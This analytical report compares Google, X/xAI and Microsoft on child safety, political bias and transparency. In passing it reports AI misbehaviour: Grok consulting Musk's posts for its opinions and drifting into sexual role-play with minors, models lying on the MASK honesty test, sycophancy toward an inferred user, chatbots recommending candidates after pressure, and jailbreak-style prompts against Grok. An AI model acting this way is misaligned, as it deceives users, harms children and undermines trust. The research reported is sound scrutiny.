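The most serious claims about children and a chatbot linked to Google concern Character.AI, a product that Google did not run. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. Other families also sued, and one alleged that a chatbot had told a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

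Google said it had not been involved in developing Character.AI's products (Fortune, 2025). The families' lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had built the underlying technology at Google while working on LaMDA. The lawyers could also point to the 2024 deal, on which Google spent $2.7 billion two months before Garcia sued. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed the claims against Google to proceed.

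On 7 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case, and they settled four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The terms are secret, and no court decided who was right. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings.

The settlement is poor evidence about Google's conduct, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones. A better, narrower argument against Google is that it had reportedly refused to release the founders' chatbot in 2021, and three years later it paid a large sum to rehire them and license technology from their company, which had offered a chatbot to teenagers.

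Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in autumn 2025, about three years after opening. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and that one founder, Noam Shazeer, has since moved to OpenAI. Forty attorneys general have asked the court to protect children in any sale of the business (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

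### Finding abuse images on Twitter

Platforms look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) mainly with digital fingerprints. Microsoft and a Dartmouth College professor developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It shrinks a picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records as numbers how the shading changes within each square. These numbers stay nearly the same when a picture is resized, so a platform can compare each upload with a list of known abuse images. Twitter began using PhotoDNA in 2013. American companies must report the CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the law does not require them to look for it.

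Fingerprints do not make up for mishandled reports from the public. In *Doe v. Twitter*, the main American lawsuit, two boys said that a trafficker had tricked them into making sexual videos at 13. One of them found a video on Twitter in January 2020, reported it and sent identification to prove his age. Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies. The video had about 167,000 views by the time Twitter removed it, after a Department of Homeland Security agent stepped in.

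A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Section 230 protected Twitter from most of the claims. It allowed two to continue, one that the company was too slow to tell the national centre once it knew about the video, and one that its reporting tools were badly designed. The events in the case took place under the old management, so Musk did not create Twitter's weakness in this area.

X's record after Musk took over is mixed. The company said it suspended 12.4 million accounts for child exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million the year before, and sent 850,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, up from 98,000. Such a large increase in one year probably reflects mostly better detection, which gives X a respectable defence, though it could also reflect more abuse on the site.

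The improvement was not steady, though. X's answers to the Australian regulator, eSafety, showed that the share of abuse material the company detected before anyone complained fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after the sale. X said the rate had since recovered. In spring 2023, Stanford researchers found that the fingerprint check had missed dozens of known images. X fixed the check after they reported the problem.

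X left some of eSafety's other questions blank or gave plainly inadequate answers, including on how many safety staff remained. In October 2023 the regulator fined it A$610,500. Google's failure in the same inquiry was similar but less serious. It gave generic answers to some questions and received a formal warning. X contested the fine, arguing that eSafety had addressed its questions to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed after a merger in March 2023. The Australian courts rejected this argument, which is a reason to treat X and Twitter as the same company when forecasting X's conduct.

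### Companions and Kids Mode

xAI gave Grok animated companions in July 2025. Ani is a flirtatious anime character in a short black dress, and Rudi is a red panda with a foul-mouthed alter ego, Bad Rudi. An image generator with a "spicy" mode followed in August, as TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* recalled. The app already had a Kids Mode by then, but Time magazine found that Ani was available even with it on.

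Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026 and rated it "unacceptable", a grade worse than Gemini's. Grok's website did not ask for a user's age. The app did, and it gave users who said they were under 18 ordinary chat, story and trivia modes and one companion, Good Rudi, who tells stories. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions and offering sexual role-play.

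Grok's adult companions reward users who return on successive days with a "streak" that unlocks clothing for the character, and the app sends notifications, some of them sexual, inviting users to resume a scene. The testers did not use elaborate tricks to get past the safeguards. Gemini failed teenagers because its model agreed too readily, whereas much of what Grok exposed them to came from a feature that worked as designed and checked age only by asking users to type a birth year.

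The allegation that Grok's training data contained CSAM is harder to assess. One public basis for it is a September 2025 Business Insider investigation, in which 12 of more than 30 current and former workers said they had come across sexually explicit material while labelling data, including users' requests for sexual images of children. Workers were supposed to flag anything illegal so that Grok would not learn from it. Nobody outside the company has inspected the data, so it is unknown how much they missed.

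This kind of contamination is not unique to xAI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public dataset behind several image generators. Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025 after scanning material it had gathered for training. Business Insider's other finding is worse for xAI, because the companies differ in how hard they look for such material. The national centre received no reports from xAI in 2024, compared with more than 32,000 from OpenAI. X was reporting separately, and Grok could not make pictures for much of that year, which may explain part of the gap.

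xAI's suit against a user in July 2026 puts the responsibility elsewhere. The 12-page complaint, which Stanciuc describes as apparently the first of its kind, accuses a man already under arrest for exploiting minors of breaking Grok's terms of service by writing prompts to defeat its safeguards. xAI wants damages and a permanent ban. A claim of that sort is strongest if the safeguards were hard to defeat. In the parallel suits against xAI, including one at the High Court in London, the argument is about whether they were.

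### Launch dates and the ninth prediction

Grok fits the prediction that protections would follow launch. Its Kids Mode appeared up to 20 months after the chatbot and did not work properly in tests. Gemini does not fit, because Google kept minors out at first and had filters ready on the day it admitted them, though the filters proved patchy. Copilot's early rules for minors are too poorly documented to score. Microsoft's older record is mixed. The first Xbox came with parental controls, but Microsoft paid the FTC $20 million in June 2023 because Xbox had collected data from children before involving their parents.

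OpenAI had no earlier platform, but it behaved as the platform companies were predicted to. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 without asking users' ages. Italy's data protection authority blocked it the next March, partly for that reason, and OpenAI added the question on 28 April, 149 days after launch. Parental controls came 34 months after launch, and a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. Anthropic instead restricted its chatbot, Claude, to adults. Common Sense Media rated Claude "minimal risk", according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024), though a product that bars children can earn that rating more easily. The comparison with ChatGPT's "moderate" rating also needs some care, because Common Sense Media has had a partnership with OpenAI since January 2024.

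If Character.AI is included, two of the three makers without a platform were late, compared with one of the two with a platform. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, which would count slightly against the claim that platform history matters. But five companies are far too few to rely on, and reclassifying one of the late makers without a platform as not late would raise the ratio to 1.5.

The complaint about parental consent could be stronger evidence about Google than its launch dates are. Breaking COPPA is not rare among large firms, as the Xbox case shows, and Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over its voice assistant's recordings of children. But Google's 2019 settlement, according to the FTC's summary, required it to obtain verifiable consent before collecting children's data. If the FTC found that Google had skipped that step again with Gemini, Google would have broken the same rule twice, the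 second time after paying $170 million to settle. The FTC has published no such finding.

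## Disputes over political bias

The twelfth prediction was that X's rules on political content would follow whoever owned it at the time, and that Google's and Microsoft's would follow whichever government was in power. It is harder to score than the prediction about children, which depended mostly on dates. American politicians have accused all three companies of bias but have seldom explained what an unbiased service would look like, and researchers trying to measure bias have measured several different things.

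### From hearings to purchasing rules

Republicans in the House of Representatives began holding hearings on platform bias in 2018. That September Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, denied that the company made decisions based on ideology but admitted that its software had unfairly filtered about 600,000 accounts, including those of some members of Congress, out of search suggestions and results. In December a Democratic congresswoman asked Sundar Pichai why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Donald Trump, and he explained that nobody at Google picks the results by hand.

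The complaint had some basis. In 2024 Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in Nature that after the 2020 election Twitter had suspended users of pro-Trump hashtags about 4.4 times as often as users of pro-Biden hashtags. But the pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to unreliable sites, even when politically balanced panels of ordinary people judged the reliability. Twitter could therefore have produced the gap by applying the same rule to everyone, though the study could not show that it had.

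In December 2022 Musk gave several journalists access to Twitter's internal messages, and they published extracts as the Twitter Files. The extracts showed that staff had argued over the decision in 2020 to block a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and that Twitter had used tools to quietly limit the reach of particular accounts. Matt Taibbi, who wrote the first instalment, reported that Twitter had acted on requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign, and that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision. Because Musk chose the journalists, and other researchers could not search the messages, the files are better evidence of particular decisions than of any overall pattern.

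Trump sued Twitter and YouTube in 2021 for suspending him after the attack on the Capitol. A judge dismissed the Twitter suit in 2022 because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. X nevertheless agreed in February 2025 to pay about $10 million, while Musk was working for Trump's administration. YouTube settled that September for $24.5 million, most of it for a new White House ballroom, and admitted no wrongdoing. Because the law favored the companies, their payments are better evidence that they wanted good relations with the president than that they had been biased.

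By March 2025, the dispute had extended to chatbots. That month Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including Google and Microsoft but not xAI, whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. In July, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Microsoft and three other companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, although Microsoft's Copilot had declined to produce a ranking.

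On 23 July Trump signed an order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not correct the problem, the agency can charge it for the cost of removing the model. The order's first example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. This is plainly Gemini, though the order does not name Google.

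The White House budget office issued its guidance that December, three weeks after the order's deadline. The office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts by March 2026 and to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from vendors. It did not set a minimum score for neutrality. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by a researcher who has measured the slant of chatbots, had already criticized the administration for offering no way to define or measure ideological bias.

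### What the feeds promoted

The accusation in Congress was that platforms suppressed conservatives. Researchers who audited the feeds mostly found a small tilt the other way.

The Brookings experiment found that YouTube's recommendations drifted slightly to the right. The researchers placed videos on a left-to-right scale based on where they had been shared among 1,230 political communities on Reddit, a discussion site. A video that conservative communities tended to share got a conservative score. A language model then estimated scores for other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions. On this scale, the drift was larger than YouTube's tendency to show people more of their own side. But the scores depend on who shared a video, which is not always a good guide to what it argues.

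The audit by Haroon and colleagues, which used automated browsers, also suggested a right-wing bias. Iyer (2023) reports in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* that YouTube offered browsers simulating very right-wing users fewer suggestions from the left. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who had audited YouTube himself, told Iyer to be careful with the results because real people do not follow recommendations blindly.

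The best experiment on X is reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on one of X's two feeds, randomly assigned. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, ranks posts and adds some from other accounts. The researchers surveyed 4,965 people before and after.

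Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several questions. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the difference was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties and their dislike of the other party did not change measurably. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on political views.

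This difference probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. That would help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. A Democrat could cite the algorithm's larger boost to conservative posts as proof of bias, while a Republican could point out that the algorithmic feed still showed nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

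Musk is not responsible for all of the platform's rightward tilt. In 2021, before he bought the company, Twitter's own researchers reported that its ranking amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment after the purchase but a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and they had no comparable measurements from before the sale.

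### How Democrats and Republicans rate chatbots

The largest study of political bias in chatbots is Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), which reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters did not know which model had written which answer. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant that raters saw, especially among Republicans.

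Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that raters saw a left-wing lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. xAI's models ranked second to OpenAI's in perceived left-wing slant, although Musk had founded the company partly to counter "woke" AI.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed models on the same political scale as American voters by asking them 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 people. Grok was the most conservative family of models on average, but it was still on the Democratic side of the scale, like every other model in the sample. The two results for Grok are compatible, because a model can choose more conservative survey answers than other models and still write paragraphs that sound liberal to readers.

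A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on three tests, and on the most partisan survey items their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75% to 82% of the time. When the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted far to the right. Some of the measured slant may therefore come from models adapting to the sort of person who usually asks such questions.

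### Grok's instructions and Musk's opinions

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and said he was working on it. On 10 July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day Grok named low fertility rates instead.

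To test whether such changes added up to a trend, The New York Times put 41 political questions, written by the polling organisation NORC, to versions of Grok running on successive system prompts. Between May and 11 July, more than half the answers moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. xAI could shift Grok's politics by changing a few lines of the system prompt, but not always in the direction Musk wanted.

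Grok's own record of its searches showed that it consulted Musk's posts. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Before answering "Israel", it searched X for what Musk had written on the subject. Others got similar results, and in a test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 sources cited were about Musk. Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to look for Musk's views. A few days later xAI confirmed the behaviour, explaining that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked for the views of the company or Musk instead. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

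xAI's explanation is believable, and it exposes a gap in the federal rules. A vendor can disclose its ideological choices by publishing its system prompt, as xAI does, but nobody could have found this behaviour by reading the prompt. Outsiders can, however, look for changes in the answers themselves. For *Don't Change My View* (2025), researchers rewrote Grok 4's published prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and their statistical method picked up the shift. That was an artificial change, and probably a larger one than a company would make if it hoped to escape notice.

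Musk's influence also extends to Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites an earlier finding that both encyclopedias mostly framed politics from the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example. Both encyclopedias report that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion ban in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives as almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The added description is true, so a reader could also see it as useful background.

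### Copilot and election questions

Microsoft has faced fewer accusations of partisanship, and the better-documented complaint about its chatbot is that it gets facts about elections wrong. In the autumn of 2023, researchers tested Bing Chat on a Swiss national election and two German state elections. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) reports that, of 1,374 answers the researchers checked by hand, 420 contained a factual error, 538 evaded the question and 416 were accurate. The errors included wrong election dates and invented scandals. Bing often named a man who had retired from politics more than a year earlier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse. Its answers were accurate more often in English (52%) than in German (28%) or French (19%).

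Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the examples, and advised people to use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although "Balanced" remained the default. When the researchers repeated some questions about a month later, answers about polls had improved, but Bing still made up some allegations when asked to explain corruption allegations against a politician.

Microsoft did more the following year. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes tests around three German state elections in 2024. After the researchers reported their early findings, Copilot went from blocking about 35% of election questions to about 80%. Roughly 5% to 10% of the answers it did give had clear errors. Microsoft was the only company tested that changed its product in response, and it gave the researchers some usage data.

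In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on the American midterm elections, using questions that people commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that in an October sample 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a quarter of Copilot's voting answers were wrong or outdated. The test's questions about political attacks covered only attacks on Democrats, so they are a poor basis for judging partisan slant, but this does not affect the findings on voting information. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to how Copilot answers election questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before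 Midterms* (2026). The article also noted that Microsoft and SpaceX, unlike Google, had published no policy for the midterms.

An error rate of one in four is not clearly better than the 31% of 2023, though the questions, languages and models all differed. It is also hard to blame on Microsoft's past, because Claude, whose maker Anthropic never ran a platform, got one voting answer in three wrong. Anthropic objected that part of the test might have bypassed Claude's safeguards. In a separate study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

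### Passing one test and failing another

A chatbot can be neutral in one sense and biased in another.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal refusal | Ask whom to vote for, as voters of different views | Gemini declined every time; Grok gave in to two of three voters |
| Equal treatment | Set the same task for each side | Gemini 97%, Grok 96% |
| Fairness in both parties' eyes | Ask Democrats and Republicans to rate answers | Gemini closest to neutral; Grok leaned left |
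| Agreement with the evidence | Check answers against officials and experts | Gemini's model wrong on 45% to 60% of German election questions in 2024 |

Evidence on equal refusal comes from a test that NPR ran before the midterms. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, found that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, the reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York, and all five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned being in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent. Grok broke its own rule against recommending candidates but treated left and right alike.

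The equal-treatment scores come from Anthropic, which published a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts in November 2025. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. Anthropic's own model graded the responses, which is a reason for caution, but it ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude. The test would not have detected Grok looking up Musk's posts, because Grok did that when users asked for its own opinion.

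Google's Gemini chatbot blocked almost all questions about the German elections in 2024, so its users rarely saw the errors that AlgorithmWatch found when it queried the underlying model directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a scoring system designed to stop models from doing well by refusing to answer. A judge model compares each answer with one left-wing and one right-wing answer to the same question, and separately scores whether the answer is helpful and reaches a real conclusion.

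Accuracy can also conflict with balance. Suppose the parties disagree on 100 factual questions, and the evidence supports the Democrats on 60 and the Republicans on 40. A chatbot that got everything right would agree with the Democrats 60% of the time and look biased. To agree with each party equally often, it would have to get at least ten answers wrong. The same would be true with the parties reversed. The federal order requires both truthfulness and neutrality but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

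### The owner and the government of the day

Twitter's history foreshadowed how xAI would handle Grok. A forecaster in October 2023 knew that in December 2022 Twitter had banned an account that tracked Musk's private jet and, the same day, written a rule against posting live locations. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers raised the reach of Musk's posts after one drew fewer views than one of President Biden's. Musk later complained publicly about particular Grok answers, and xAI changed them, sometimes overnight. Few companies adjust a product so openly to one person's political opinions, so the parallel is fairly strong evidence that the platform's history was predictive. However, xAI had less control over Grok's answers than over the rules it set, and those answers have continued to contradict Musk.

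At Google, the prediction fits YouTube much better than Gemini. After Trump returned to office, YouTube settled with him and offered banned creators a way to return. Gemini's limits on election questions began under Biden and remained under Trump. Google also paused Gemini's generation of images of people while a Democrat was president, after complaints that came largely from the right. Public embarrassment explains that decision better than which party held power.

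The Microsoft change that best fits this pattern was at LinkedIn, its professional network, which in July 2025 stopped listing the misgendering of transgender people as an example of hateful content. Copilot's election rules became stricter after researchers complained, apparently without a government request. The federal purchasing rules now give Google and Microsoft a financial reason to adjust their chatbots' politics. If they do, Gemini's and Copilot's answers should have moved to the right since March 2026, more than those of models whose makers do not sell to the American government.

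## Transparency reports, researcher access and model cards

Anyone can test a chatbot's politics by asking it questions, but outsiders can check most other things a company says about its products only if the company publishes information or lets them collect it. Two predictions concern this openness. The first is that X would restrict outside scrutiny of Grok, and the second is that the firms would rank in the same order on disclosure as before.

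Platforms disclose information mainly through transparency reports and researcher access. A transparency report gives totals, such as the number of posts removed, government demands received and users who won an appeal. Outsiders can follow the trend but can't tell whether the decisions were right. X reported suspending about 2,400 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2024, compared with about 105,000 in the second half of 2021. X may have changed its rules, switched to limiting the reach of posts, or stopped looking for violations. Researcher access is better for answering such questions because researchers can examine and count the posts themselves.

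AI developers publish model cards and safety frameworks. Outsiders can repeat a model card's tests if the questions are public, but not if the company keeps them private. A safety framework sets out in advance how the developer will test for severe risks and respond to the results, so outsiders can compare the model card with those commitments.

xAI's framework and its card for Grok 4, both from August 2025, can be compared in this way. In the framework, xAI undertook to release only models that lie on fewer than half the questions in a public test called MASK. The test asks a model a question in a situation that rewards lying, asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie when the model's beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the rate was 43%. Grok 4 had therefore passed, but a model that lied on 49% of the questions would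 have passed too. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks without announcing it, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure.

### How open the platforms were

Google began publishing government requests for data and removals in 2010, before most of its rivals. YouTube added quarterly figures on its own removals in 2018. From 2021 it estimated the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which was 16 to 18 in every 10,000 for the last quarter of 2020. This rate is more useful than a count of removals, which can rise because people upload more bad videos. In July 2022 YouTube opened a programme that gave university researchers free access to more public data, such as titles, view counts and comments. But the programme did not show what YouTube had recommended to whom, so people studying its recommendations had to build automated browsers or recruit volunteers.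 In August 2023 Google withdrew a function that listed the videos related to a given one.

Microsoft published its first report on police requests in 2013 and later added figures on abusive content. It had less public data to share with researchers, since Windows has no public feed. LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, has public profiles, but it spent about five years in court trying to stop hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, from collecting them.

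Twitter was the most open of the three for most of its history. It let outside programmers read public posts from its first year, published transparency reports from 2012, and in 2018 released archives of posts from government influence campaigns. In January 2021 it gave approved academics free access to its full archive, up to 10 million posts a month. Researchers used Twitter data to study subjects as varied as elections and earthquakes, partly because it was much easier to get than Facebook's.

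In February 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to its API. Musk said that scammers and "opinion manipulators" were abusing it and that a fee with an identity check would stop them. The new basic plan cost $100 a month and let a user read 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the academic allowance. Plans for larger volumes reportedly started at $42,000 a month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed academics that September and counted 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform, Reuters reported. The EU later fined X partly over researcher access.

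Musk's reason had some basis, because bots did use the free service, but the company could have kept it free for vetted academics and charged everyone else. Within weeks Twitter did publish part of the code that ranks posts, but not the data outsiders would need to see what the code did. It published no full transparency reports between July 2022 and September 2024.

X also sued two research groups. On 31 July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, alleging that the group had collected posts in breach of X's terms and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had published screenshots of big companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X argued that the group had set up an account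 to produce pairings that hardly any real user would see. A Texas judge let the case proceed in August 2024, a few months after Media Matters laid off staff and blamed its legal costs.

Ending free data access proved less unusual than it seemed in early 2023, though platforms still rarely sue the people who study them. Reddit began charging for its data in summer 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook.

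On the platform record up to October 2022, Twitter ranks first, Google second and Microsoft third. A year later, Google ranks first and X last.

### Release dates and card dates

Model cards are most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to rely on the model and the developer can still easily hold it back. For each company, the table gives the earliest date supported by press reports or the company's own documents.

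| Model | Release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
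| Grok 4.20 | Mid-February 2026, as a public beta | 7 April 2026 | About 7 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| MAI-Vision-1 | October 2025 | None by July 2026 | More than 8 months |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2 June 2026 | Same day, by Microsoft's account | None |

Google's delay drew the most attention because it had promised governments that it would publish such reports. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the model card was "forthcoming". Google also treated the release as an experiment, but it weakened that excuse by opening the model to all Gemini users within days.

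An AI governance expert called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it writes a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release, and that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow. One critic pointed out that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Dataconomy, 2025). British lawmakers also questioned whether Google had kept its commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

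Google has since published model cards for its main models promptly. The list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only the date each card was last updated. For Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, that is the day of release, so those cards cannot have been late. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 27 June 2025, and the list does not show that the first card came out in April or that it was late.

xAI had no card ready for Grok 4. It said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The launch came the day after Grok had praised Hitler on X, and Musk's team did not mention the episode in its hour-long demonstration, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noted. Nor did xAI mention it in the card six weeks later, although the card has a passage on political bias and on Grok's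 power to "alter the shape of public discourse". xAI also cited testing by third parties without naming them.

xAI pointed instead to its published system prompts, and these are a real form of openness that Google and Microsoft do not match. But Willison (2025) found a hole in it. The instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts were not among the prompts it had published. Outsiders could read some of what xAI told Grok and had no way of knowing that there was more.

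The two Grok cards that xAI published on time covered a cheaper version and a modest update. For Grok 4.20, xAI could make much the same defence as Google, since a beta keeps changing and xAI tested the finished model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is more informative than the first one. It reports that the lying rate on a modified version of MASK had dropped from 43% to 27%. It also reports that when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the model went along with it in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4.

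The Grok 4.20 model card came out three months after Grok had flooded X with sexualised pictures, but it contains no test of the image tool Grok uses. The tests cover text, and the outside testers concentrated on catastrophic risks. By comparison, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* describes how the company's red team tested an image generator, and lists nudity and sexual content among the risks.

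The trade site Forkast criticised xAI for launching Grok 4.5 without safety documents. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed within a week. According to the card, the model was not yet available on X or in the consumer apps, so the people without information were mostly programmers. The company wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities, and the safety results come after about ten pages on coding, office work and search. They include a finding that Grok 4.5 complied with none of the test requests for child sexual abuse material. Forkast made the same complaint about Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, so the site may have published before the card appeared or missed it. Five days after that date, the company corrected several of the results, including those on self-harm.

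Microsoft's disclosure record depends on whose model is in the product. It launched Bing Chat in February 2023 without naming the model, and confirmed that it was GPT-4 only 35 days later, on 14 March. OpenAI published its own account of GPT-4's risks the same day. Microsoft has documented its own models unevenly. systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* found no separate card for MAI-Vision-1 nine months after Microsoft had named it in a Copilot announcement. The company became much more punctual in 2026, when it launched a group of seven models and wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that it was publishing "in depth safety and technical reports" that day.

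### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions, covering topics from training data sources to whistleblower policies. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95. Google scored 41, six points below its 2024 score. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place at 14. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December.

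| Topic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | 33% | 0% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 40% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 0% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 75% | 75% |

Google could be evasive too. When asked how it had acquired its training data, it replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and received no point for the answer, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

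The gap between Google and xAI is real, but the scoring probably enlarged it. Google wrote its own submission, while the researchers compiled xAI's from public documents. Developers that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The researchers also assessed Grok 3, so nothing in the Grok 4 model card counted. The fall in scores since 2024 is harder to interpret, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and others had become stricter.

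Microsoft was one of seven companies that declined to take part, and it has no score. The companies gave reasons such as being too busy or not seeing themselves as AI developers, but Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason. In 2024 Microsoft scored 62 to Google's 47, but its score was for Phi-2, a small research model that anyone could download, and it is easier to be open about such a model than about one that runs a flagship product.

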